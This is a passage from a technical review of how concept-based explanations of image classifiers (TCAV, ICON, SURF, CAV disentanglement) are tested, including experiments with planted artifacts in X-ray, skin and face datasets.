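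Kumar and Ahuja's replacement, SURF, multiplies each concept score by its stated importance and adds up the products, which is close to what a reader could do in her head with the explanation. They checked the three measures on an image classifier's last layer, where they knew the exact explanation because the layer is linear and its weights can serve as concepts. They then replaced the importance numbers with random ones, and then the concept vectors too. A good measure should give a worse score at each step. The table shows the percentage of images for which the surrogate and the model agreed on the top class.

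| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| Random importance numbers | 100 | 9.0 | 97.5 |
| Random vectors and numbers | 3.3 | 97.6 | 1.3 |

ConceptSHAP's measure gave the meaningless explanation a far higher score than the exact one, and ICE's measure could not detect false importance numbers. SURF's agreement on the top class is also a weak test, since it fell by only 2.5 points when the importance numbers were made random. SURF therefore also compares the full lists of class probabilities, with an error of 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The error was 0.86 for the random importance numbers and 0.88 for the fully random explanation.

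With five concepts per class, none of the seven discovery methods tested on the same classifier had an error close to zero. Sparse autoencoders did best, with an error of 0.195. ICE had an error of 0.63, although its top class matched the model's for 98.9% of images. CRAFT's top class matched for 90.6% of images, but its error was 0.88, about the same as for random vectors and numbers. Using more concepts helped only some methods. Two methods that represent each concept as a subspace of several directions improved steadily and then levelled off, while CRAFT, ICE and ConceptSHAP gained little or got worse on at least one of SURF's two error measures.

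CRAFT explains a class using concepts found in images that the model assigns to that class, but SURF applies those concepts to images of every class. Kumar and Ahuja say this mismatch is a main cause of the errors. CRAFT's importance numbers are also shares of variation with no sign or unit, so they may rank concepts sensibly but fail as multipliers in a sum. SURF shows that a reader can't reconstruct the model's full output from a CRAFT explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the concepts are wrong for the class they were meant to explain.

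Kumar and Ahuja also reject the common alternative of deleting concepts and measuring how far the output falls, the kind of test that favoured Sobol indices in *Sparks of Explainability*. Setting a concept's score to zero may not remove the concept fully, or may alter others. It can also produce activations unlike any the network has processed, and the output for these is a poor guide to the network's normal behaviour. Their own measure avoids deletion but works only for the last layer, because in earlier layers the relation between concepts and output is not a simple sum.

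## Experiments with artifacts planted in the training data

Kumar and Ahuja had an exact answer to compare explanations with, but only for a network's last layer. If "ruler" gets a high TCAV score in an earlier layer of a melanoma classifier, the analyst has no list of the classifier's real reasons to check the score against. Researchers can supply a reason by adding an artifact to the training images of one class. They then train a network on those images and check whether an explanation method reports the artifact.

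### Why a planted artifact gives a known answer

Experiments with planted artifacts usually compare two networks. One learns from images in which the artifact indicates a class, and the other learns from the same images without the artifact. A good explanation method should report the artifact only for the first network, so researchers can count both misses and false alarms.

A planted artifact predicts the class, but the network may still ignore it, for instance because the genuine evidence is easier to learn. Researchers therefore have to alter the artifact in test images and record how the predictions change. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses 5,000 images of handwritten digits and puts a watermark on every training image of a 6. One test set repeats this pattern. In another, the watermark appears on 20% of the images, spread over all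 ten digits, so it no longer predicts the digit. A network that relies on the watermark should be less accurate on this second set.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) makes the planted property slightly less reliable. In one task, the network has to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background matches the right answer in 98% of the training images. The other 2% are counterexamples, from which a network could learn to ignore the background. The two properties are balanced in the 1,000 test images, so a network that relies on the background does badly.

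### Captions on photographs of cabs and cucumbers

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in the 2018 version of their TCAV paper. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each picture. A noise level p set how often a random word replaced the correct caption. At p = 0, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At p = 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit". At p = 1, all the captions were random, so they couldn't help a network classify the pictures. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

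To find out whether a network relied on the image or the caption, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. Accuracy should still be high if the network recognises cabs by their appearance, and low if it relies on the captions. For each class they then trained one CAV for the image and one for the caption. For the caption examples, they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption so that only the word was recognisable.

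For cabs, the networks used the image more than the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image was high. For cucumbers, accuracy on caption-free photographs rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image. Kim and colleagues call the match close but give no measure of agreement.

Accuracy on images without captions only approximates how much a network relies on the image rather than the caption, as the TCAV paper acknowledges. Suppose the image adds 3 points to the cab logit and a correct caption adds 5, while the other two logits stay at 0. Without the caption, the network still predicts "cab", so its accuracy doesn't fall and the test counts it as relying on the image, although the caption contributes more. Testing the network on a photograph of a cab captioned "cucumber" would reveal this. The experiment is better evidence that TCAV scores follow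 large changes in what a network uses than that they rank two concepts correctly when a network uses both.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In the caption test, the researchers knew which two concepts to compare, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Kim, studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They describe an engineer who has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and hasn't been told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images.

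The experiments used three planted signals: the letters "MGH" as a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Networks were trained to sort 12,282 hand radiographs into five age groups, 5,778 knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. A signal always marked a single class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

The researchers then checked whether a network used the signal. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class:

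spurious score = images that switch to the marked class / images tested

If a network puts 160 tag-free hands into age groups other than "pre-puberty", and pasting in the tag moves 144 of them to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class. This check is stronger than the caption test's because it shows that the signal changes the output.

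They compared explanations from the two kinds of network in three ways.

| Measure | Explanation under test | Compared with | A useful method gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious network, images with the signal | An ideal explanation that reports only the signal | Similar explanations |
| Cause for concern | Spurious network, images without the signal | Normal network, images without the signal | Different explanations |
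| False alarm | Normal network, images with the signal | Spurious network, images with the signal | Different explanations |

The cause-for-concern measure represents the engineer's situation when she has no images with the tag or doesn't know that the tag matters. Only a difference in the explanations of ordinary images could then warn her.

The researchers used TCAV on the hand radiographs to test the planted signals and six regions that radiologists inspect when judging the age of a hand, including the wrist and the finger joints. They used 325 images per concept and trained each linear classifier 100 times. They compared pairs of networks with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution, at a significance threshold of 0.05.

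TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even then. The networks trained on blurred backgrounds had also passed the threshold of 0.85, so weak reliance on the blur can't explain the miss. When the researchers compared only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks for any of the three signals. In the same paper's user study, the 200 participants also could not reliably reject spurious networks unless they knew about the signal.

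A network can rely on a spurious feature without any change in the TCAV scores of ordinary concepts. Suppose a normal network's logit is 2 × wrist and a spurious network's logit is 2 × wrist + 5 × tag. Moving the activations along "wrist" changes both logits at the same rate, so "wrist" gets the same TCAV score in both networks, provided its vector has no tag component. Still, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the explanations are identical, especially with only six concepts to compare.

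The evidence on false alarms is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV is less prone to them than saliency maps, but they found no significant difference on the false-alarm measure, where by their own definition similar explanations are a bad sign. Saliency maps clearly give false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely maps for hand radiographs with the tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Plain gradient maps scored 0.65 for spurious networks and 0.56 for normal ones, so they highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it.

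ACE discovers its own concepts, so it might find an artifact that nobody has named. Adebayo and colleagues examined its first step, which cuts images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur. That 25% might still be enough for the tags to form a cluster, but a background blur has no segment of its own, so ACE has nothing to cluster.

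### Whether explanations contain a warning that people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how these experiments compare explanations. The three measures use a different unit for each type of explanation, so TCAV's scores can't be compared with a saliency map's. The measures may also fail to identify a useless method. When the researchers constructed artificial saliency maps, pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, while ideal maps scored 1.000.

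They replaced the comparison with a prediction task. For each artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They then trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy on these test explanations is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the scale is the same for every type of explanation.

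The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The artifacts were a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole picture. The concept method was Concept Model Extraction, which extracts concept labels from a network's activations, so the results are not a direct retest of TCAV. The table gives the scores for this method, and the last column covers only images that had no artifact and did not belong to the marked class.

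| Images | Artifact | All images | Unmarked images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.715 | 0.578 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.707 | 0.596 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.744 | 0.652 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 0.595 | 0.562 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.720 | 0.636 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.569 | 0.566 |

All the scores exceed 0.5 by more than the margin of error, which is at most 0.04. Even the explanation of an unmarked image from an unrelated class contains a trace of the artifact that the network learned. Cardozo and colleagues had no clear hypothesis for why this happens, but they suggest that a spurious correlation can affect how a network extracts features from other classes. Saliency maps contained more information than concepts in five of the six cases and allowed almost perfect detection on 3dshapes, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of the artifact in maps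 of unmarked images.

This result is compatible with the earlier failure of TCAV. The classifier did not need the artifact's name, but it was trained on 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on that artifact. The engineer with one arthritis network has no such collection, and to build one she would already have to know what to look for. The experiment shows that concept explanations can contain information about an artifact nobody has listed, but an auditor cannot yet extract it. A classifier that recognised reliance on artifacts absent from its training would be much more useful to her, but the experiment did not test for that.

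### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Adebayo and Cardozo focused mainly on artifacts that a method misses. A method can also make the opposite error and report an artifact that the network never learned, because the artifact is correlated with something else in the auditing dataset. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that addresses this error. The group includes Pahde and Dreyer, who helped propose pattern-based CAVs.

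ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class label. It starts with two tables, H and C, which have one row per image. H contains the activations, and C contains the concept labels and the class label. ICON rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

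Its first step is partial least squares, a statistical technique for relating two tables that both have many correlated columns. It searches for weights u and v, each of length 1, that make

cov(Hu, Cv)

as large as possible. Hu is a weighted sum of activations, and Cv is a weighted sum of concepts. In a skin classifier, the first such pair might connect one combination of activations with "mostly melanoma, plus some ruler". ICON subtracts what this pair accounts for from both tables and searches again. It stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

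Each pair is a mixture of concepts, so ICON then divides the credit among them by sequential allocation. It ranks the concepts in a pair by the size of their weights in v and uses them one at a time to predict Hu. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that higher-ranked concepts have not already explained.

Suppose a network uses a microscope artifact, and a timestamp appears in most of the same images. The microscope has a correlation of 0.8 with Hu, the timestamp has a correlation of 0.72 with Hu, and the two artifacts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The share of variance that a concept explains by itself is the square of its correlation, so separate tests would give the microscope 0.64 and the timestamp 0.52. ICON ranks the microscope higher because its correlation is stronger, and gives it 0.64. The timestamp gets 0 because its correlation with Hu is fully explained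 by its correlation with the microscope (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), so adding it does not improve the prediction.

ICON weights these credits by how much of the layer's variance each pair covers and adds them up. The importance scores of all the concepts and the class label sum to 1 together with an unexplained share, which is the variance that nothing on the list accounts for. A large unexplained share can mean that the list omits something the layer encodes, or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture. ICON doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

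To reduce false alarms, Rane and colleagues adopted the convention of giving all the shared variance to the top-ranked concept. This misassigns credit when two correlated concepts both matter. If Hu equals 0.6 × microscope + 0.4 × timestamp and the correlation between the two concepts is again 0.9, the microscope gets 97% of the credit and the timestamp 3%. An analyst would probably dismiss the timestamp, although the network uses it.

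### A simulation with 100 concepts

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON with ToyBrains, a program that draws small images of coloured shapes. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 affected the images. Of the 85 that didn't, 60 were correlated with one of the 15 that did. Because the researchers controlled the simulation, they could measure a concept's true importance, which is the share of a layer's variance that results from changing the concept. They trained 90 networks and gave each explanation method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

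The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated importance scores, after scaling each set of scores to sum to 1. If the true scores for three concepts are (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the estimated scores are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
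| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best alternatives to ICON were standard statistical measures. Marginal R², the variance that a concept explains by itself, came second in the earlier layer. Partial R², the drop in explained variance when an analyst removes a concept from a regression on all the concepts, came second in the next layer and slightly ahead of ICON at the logit. Linear probes, which score a concept by how well a linear model can predict it from the activations, did worse than these measures, as did CAVs. The comparison is not entirely fair to probes and CAVs because their scores are not shares of variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that part of their error comes from this difference in scale.

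The effect of correlation doesn't depend on that difference in scale. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's score rose 8- to 12-fold with a linear probe, but at most 1.2-fold with ICON. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it in the layer before the logit.

However, the simulation suits ICON's convention of giving shared variance to the strongest concept. The program independently sampled the 15 concepts that affect the images, and the concepts correlated with them did not themselves affect the images, so the convention was always right among the listed concepts. The simulation contains no case where two correlated concepts both matter, as in the microscope and timestamp example, but clinical data may contain many.

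### A microscope lens in the skin images

ISIC 2019, the collection of skin images in which Pahde and colleagues planted a timestamp, is a common test bed for concept methods. It holds 25,331 close-up images in nine diagnostic classes, including melanoma and harmless moles. Some images contain surgical skin markings, band-aids, rulers or reflections. Previous studies have found that classifiers can use these as shortcuts.

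Rane and colleagues removed the 795 images that already showed a microscope lens, then trained ten VGG-16 networks with an artificial lens inserted into 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images. To measure how much each network relied on the lens, they compared its accuracy on test images with the lens in the same share of melanomas as in training and on test images without it. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points in the 10% network to 7.0 in the 90% network. These differences look small partly because accuracy is averaged over all the classes, and the lens marks only one.

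They then audited all ten networks on the same images. At the logits, ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0% to 43% as the networks relied on it more. The scores in other layers helped distinguish encoding the lens from using it. The early layers of both the clean network and the 40% network encoded the lens because it was visible in the images. Only in the 40% network did the lens keep a large share up to the logits.

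The test for false alarms used only the clean network, whose training images did not contain the lens. The researchers audited it on nine versions of the test images, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12%, while the scores from ordinary and pattern-based CAVs stayed high and fluctuated irregularly.

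The probe errs because the clean network separates melanoma from other lesions, so the probe can predict "lens" whenever the activations indicate melanoma. If only melanoma images show the lens, this prediction is nearly always right when 90% of them show it, but usually wrong when only 10% do.

CAVs can go wrong at the low correlation too. Every image with the lens shows a melanoma, even if few melanomas have the lens, so the average difference between images with and without the lens contains most of the difference between melanoma and other lesions. If a fifth of all the images show melanoma, the β of the previous section is 0.82 when 10% of melanomas have the lens and 0.98 when 90% do. This may be why the CAV scores were high in all nine versions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found related errors independently of the ICON group. It compared ordinary CAVs with vectors trained to detect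 features that only accompany a concept, and the ordinary CAVs often classified accurately while relying heavily on such features.

In another test, the researchers added a timestamp to images that already had the lens and audited the 40% network, which had never seen a timestamp. The correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95, but ICON's score for the timestamp stayed below 1%. Pattern-based CAVs gave it about 9%, and the score from ordinary CAVs varied from 0.5% to 11% across versions of the images.

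These results are strong evidence that ICON avoids one kind of false alarm, but they don't show whether it can detect a real shortcut when the artifact and the label are highly correlated. The test with increasing reliance used images in which lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30. The false-alarm test covered high correlations, but only in networks with no shortcut to find. An auditor whose images resemble the training data might face a correlation of 0.9, and ICON could then attribute the variance to the melanoma label and miss the shortcut.

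Rane and colleagues also assume that the lens has no importance in a network trained on images without it. Such a network can't have learned to associate the lens with melanoma, but an unfamiliar object in the image may still affect its predictions. Adebayo's spurious score would test this directly.

The percentages also cover only the variance that the nine artifacts and nine classes explain together. In every hidden layer of the clean network and the 40% network, about 80% or more of the variance was unexplained. At the logits, about 55% was unexplained in the clean network and about 42% in the 40% network. Much of the unexplained variance may be harmless detail about the skin, but some could come from another shortcut.

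### How planted artifacts differ from natural ones

The letters "MGH" are the same in every marked radiograph, and the researchers chose which images to mark. Natural artifacts vary from one image to the next and are correlated with other properties of the image. For example, a physician may lay a ruler beside a lesion because the lesion is large. Size can be a legitimate reason to suspect melanoma, so an auditor has to distinguish the network's reliance on the ruler from its reliance on size. Experiments with pasted tags don't test whether a method can do this.

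Natural artifacts also tend to be rarer and less predictive than planted ones. In ISIC 2019, 260 of the 25,331 images have annotated rulers, and the correlation between ruler and melanoma is 0.18, while the lowest correlation between lens and melanoma in the false-alarm test was 0.30. Adebayo and colleagues compared networks that nearly always followed the signal with networks that hardly ever did. A network trained on hospital data may fall in between and change its prediction for a third of the images when a ruler appears. The ten networks with the lens include such intermediate cases, but for only one artifact.

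A failure in these experiments is therefore more informative than a success. TCAV missed a blur that controlled the predictions almost completely, so an auditor should not expect it to detect a fainter natural blur. ICON's success with one lens and one timestamp is weaker evidence that it would detect rulers. Like probes and CAVs, ICON assumes that concepts are encoded linearly, and it can score only the concepts on its list. It is also recent, and most of the evidence for it comes from its authors, who have also applied it to brain scans. They recommend confirming any concept it reports with a separate test.

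## Tests that change the example images and keep the model fixed

Planting an artifact requires training a new network, but an auditor often has only a finished network that she can't retrain. She can still swap the concept examples and recompute the explanation. If a melanoma network relies on rulers, the explanation should be about the same whether the photographs of rulers come from Vienna or Sydney. If the explanation changes, it depends on the photographs at least as much as on the network. A stable explanation is weaker evidence, because both sets of photographs may share a flaw, such as rulers that mostly lie beside large lesions.

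### One scene classifier, two labelled collections

In a 2023 computer-vision conference paper, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran this test on a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two auditing datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both with labels for the objects and parts in each image.

The simplest explanation was a linear model that predicts the network's output from these labels. For "hockey arena", its main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Switching to Pascal also added "dog" to the explanation for "corn field". Such a model only measures which labels occur together with the output in the images used, so different images can produce a different explanation.

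NetDissect, an older method that names single neurons, was also unstable. It compares the image regions where a neuron is most active with the regions labelled for each concept, and names the neuron after the concept with the largest overlap. In the paper's main text, 60 of 123 neurons have very different names in the two datasets, but in its appendix the count is 69. Neuron 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons overlapped strongly with both of their names, which suggests that few of them respond to both concepts. This check is less conclusive because the datasets use different vocabularies. The ADE20k label for a bus is "autobus", and every neuron among the 69 that was named "bus" with Pascal has an overlap of exactly zero with "bus" in ADE20k, probably because the label is missing there.

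As the first section noted, the two CAVs for the same concept were almost unrelated. Vocabulary can't explain this, since both datasets had labels for all 32 concepts. The mean AUC, the chance that a vector ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. The mean cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.087, according to one of the paper's figures. The paper's text gives 0.078, but the 32 values in the appendix average 0.0875. In a layer with 512 activations, the similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.04. The vectors for "ceiling" (0.267) are clearly more similar than chance, but those for "sofa" (−0.009) and "rock" (−0.024) are not.

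Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets do, for example in how often a concept occurs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because "chair" is about equally common in both (13.5% and 16.7%) and its two vectors have a similarity of only 0.034. The datasets also differ in what surrounds a concept. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

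How much a low similarity matters depends on how the vector is used. Suppose one dataset yields (1, 1) and the other (1, −1), which are at right angles, but the second activation barely varies in real images. The two vectors then work about equally well for detecting the concept, because they give any image nearly the same value. TCAV instead takes the dot product of the vector and the gradient. If the gradient is (0, 1) for every image, the first vector gives a TCAV score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared only the vectors, so their result shows how unreliable the direction is, but not how often two analysts would reach opposite conclusions.

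They also tested whether the network could plausibly use the concepts. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" assumes that the network first recognises toilets and bathtubs, in which case these should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard image network. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept ahead of the rest, and adjusted it for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for "toilet", 18.8% for "shower" and 11.1% for "bathtub". In a bird dataset that researchers often use for concept bottleneck models, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

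This comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them, while each concept got only a linear classifier trained on activations learned for another task. A network may also respond to a large toilet in the middle of a photograph without being able to find every toilet in a dataset, which is what average precision measures. A low average precision is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't refute it.

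Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using an auditing dataset that resembles the training data, concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, and at most 32 concepts, a limit based on their study with 125 participants. They concede that the first two recommendations are hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels. To measure how closely an auditing dataset resembles the training data, they retrained only the scene network's last layer on the auditing dataset to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of those predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. They treat these figures as upper bounds for any explanation from the same images, because a list of named concepts carries less information than the activations the last layer uses.

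### Layers, entanglement and position

Nicolson and colleagues looked for properties of CAVs that could produce such misleading results. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Elements, the dataset of synthetic shapes in which "red" got its high TCAV score.

They first asked whether CAVs for one concept agree across layers. Let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input with activations a₁ and a₂ in those layers,

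f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

so that a push along v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as a push along v₂ in the later one. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is linear, or linear plus a function that repeats exactly with period v₁. A single ReLU unit already breaks the rule. A push of 2 takes −1 to 1, which raises the unit's output from 0 to 1, but it takes 3 to 5, which raises the output by 2. No single v₂ matches both.

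In an ImageNet network, the ordinary vectors for "striped" were more consistent than vectors from random images. Some error remained even when the researchers optimised a second vector for consistency. But an analyst using TCAV mainly needs to know whether the concept raises or lowers the output, which doesn't require exact agreement. To measure how well layers agree on the direction of the effect, the researchers computed |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score lies above the random baseline. This measure is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four do and 0 for an even split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 6 classes and 16 concepts in ImageNet, but 23% of the values for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. For example, "striped" raised the output for "tiger" in a late layer and had no clear effect in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues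 think that CAVs from different layers capture different parts of a concept, and advise computing them in several layers.

Under their strict definition, the vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every image with the second concept has a larger dot product with that vector than every image without it. To see how entanglement arises, they trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, every triangle was red and nothing else was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar with each version, and in the third they were almost as similar as two vectors for "red".

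They attribute this to associations that the network has learned, but the concept examples changed along with the networks. In the second version of the dataset, every red shape is a triangle, so the examples of "red" show only red triangles. Subtracting the average of random images from these examples would give a vector with a triangle component even if the network represented colour and shape separately. Including red squares among the examples would help to show whether the network or the examples caused the result. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". They advise checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and keeping in mind that a high score for one concept may be due to a related one.

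A CAV depends on position if images with the concept in one place always have a larger dot product with it than images with the concept in another place. Nicolson and colleagues made concept examples with stripes only on the left or only on the right. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each, so they could arrange a CAV in the same grid and compute its length at every position. These lengths, called spatial norms, were large where the stripes were and near zero elsewhere. A network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left" had a high TCAV score for stripes on the left, while its score for stripes on the right often did not differ from the random baseline. Deliberately testing the effect of position can therefore be useful. But if the concept examples happen to show stripes only on the left, the CAV will unintentionally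 represent "stripes on the left", so the researchers advise plotting the spatial norms.

### Counterexamples in a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their advice to a network they had trained to recognise melanoma in ISIC 2019. The concept examples came from another collection of skin images, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. The researchers added labels for rulers, dark corners and dark borders. For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs.

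The vectors for the clinical concepts correctly classified only 50–65% of new images when the counterexamples were random images, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers switched to counterexamples that the experts had marked as lacking the feature altogether, and accuracy rose to 60–75%. The TCAV scores now looked convincing, because irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

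The similarities between vectors were evidence against this reading. "Regular vascular structures" was negatively related or unrelated to every concept except its opposite, "irregular vascular structures" (similarity 0.11). The examples of both concepts show blood vessels, and both concepts used the same counterexamples, which show none, so the shared part of the vectors probably represents the presence of vessels. The pattern disappeared with random counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give a meaningful TCAV score.

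The vectors for artifacts were more accurate, at 80–90%, but the result for rulers was still inconclusive. A ruler appeared to raise the melanoma output in one layer and lower it in another, although the accuracy of the vectors in those layers differed by less than one percentage point. For dark borders, the spatial norms were high only at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the concept examples made the vectors more accurate, which suggests that the original photographs had most of their borders on one side.

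### Separating "beard" from "necktie"

CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, contains many concepts that occur together. Beards and neckties both appear mostly on men. Suppose a network gives "beard", "necktie" and "male" three directions at right angles. Suppose also that, compared with faces without a tie, those with one are more often bearded by 40 percentage points and more often male by 60. The average difference between the two groups is then

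necktie + 0.4 beard + 0.6 male

If bearded faces, in turn, are 30 percentage points more likely than other faces to have ties and 60 points more likely to be male, the vector for "beard" is beard + 0.3 necktie + 0.6 male. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.71, although the network represents the concepts separately. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* reports similar directions for this pair in real networks but doesn't give a figure for the similarity.

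The method in that paper leaves the network alone and adjusts all the vectors together. It minimises

fit error + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The fit error is the same one that defines pattern-based CAVs. Each row of C is a concept vector of length 1, so CCᵀ is the table of their cosine similarities. I is the table they would have if they were all at right angles, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two vectors with a similarity of 0.71, the penalty is 2 × 0.71², or about 1. The number α sets the weight of this penalty relative to the fit error, and a further weight can make the penalty stronger or weaker for chosen pairs.

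The researchers tested this on networks that recognise blond hair in CelebA and on networks for cartoon birds, whose beak types they had linked to tail types in 70% of cases. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the vectors were at or near right angles to one another, and the average AUC was only slightly lower. Accuracy rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". With very large values of α, the vectors became perpendicular but no longer matched their concepts.

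AUC is a questionable measure of success here. In CelebA, a vector that mixes "necktie" with "male" can rank photographs with ties correctly because men wear ties, so a high AUC may partly reflect the entanglement that the method is supposed to remove. Changing the images or the activations is a better test, and the paper includes two such tests. In an image generator, adding the ordinary "necktie" vector to a face also produced a moustache and glasses, while the adjusted vector added the tie with fewer side effects. The evidence for this is a set of example pictures.

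In the other test, the researchers planted the artifacts themselves, so the right answer was known. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on half of the faces with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A network trained on these images learned to use the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector from its activations slightly improved accuracy on faces with a timestamp but clearly reduced it on clean faces. Subtracting the adjusted vector gave good accuracy on both. This result is encouraging for unrelated artifacts, but it comes from one network and one pair of planted artifacts.

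### Related concepts at forced right angles

A layer with far more activations than concepts can represent the concepts as perpendicular vectors, but a network doesn't have to do this. Even concepts that vary independently can have directions at 45 degrees, as the concept and the distractor did in the earlier two-activation example. Assuming a right angle is even harder to justify for concepts with related meanings. Nicolson and colleagues give the example of "blue" and "sky", which nobody should treat as independent. CelebA's list also includes related concepts, such as "goatee" and "no beard", since a goatee is a kind of beard.

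Suppose a network represents "beard" as (1, 0) and "goatee" as (0.8, 0.6). If the adjustment turns both vectors equally until they are at right angles, they become (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). If an output equals the second activation, adding a beard doesn't change it, but the adjusted "beard" vector has a sensitivity of −0.45 for every image, so its TCAV score is 0. An analyst would wrongly report that beards always lower the output, because the adjustment removed an entanglement that was really part of the concept.

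A practical test is whether someone could change one concept in a photograph and leave the other alone. A man can take off his tie and keep his beard, so it makes sense to ask for the separate effect of each, even if the true directions aren't perpendicular. A beard and a goatee fail the test, because he can't keep a goatee and have no beard. The method allows for such cases by relaxing the penalty for chosen pairs, but the user has to know which pairs to choose. She can't work this out from the similarities alone, because a value of 0.7 could come from the photographs, the network's representation or the meaning of the words.

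### Who supplies the concept images

In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) produced misleading examples on purpose, unlike the accidental ones described earlier. They made small changes to the pixels of concept images to move the network's activations for them towards those of another concept. Pictures of corgis then seemed to be an important concept for the class "honeycomb", and stripes no longer seemed important for "zebra", although the network and the images it classified stayed the same. Changes made for one network often misled TCAV on networks with other architectures too. Random noise in the concept images also lowered scores, so poor image quality alone might hide an important concept.

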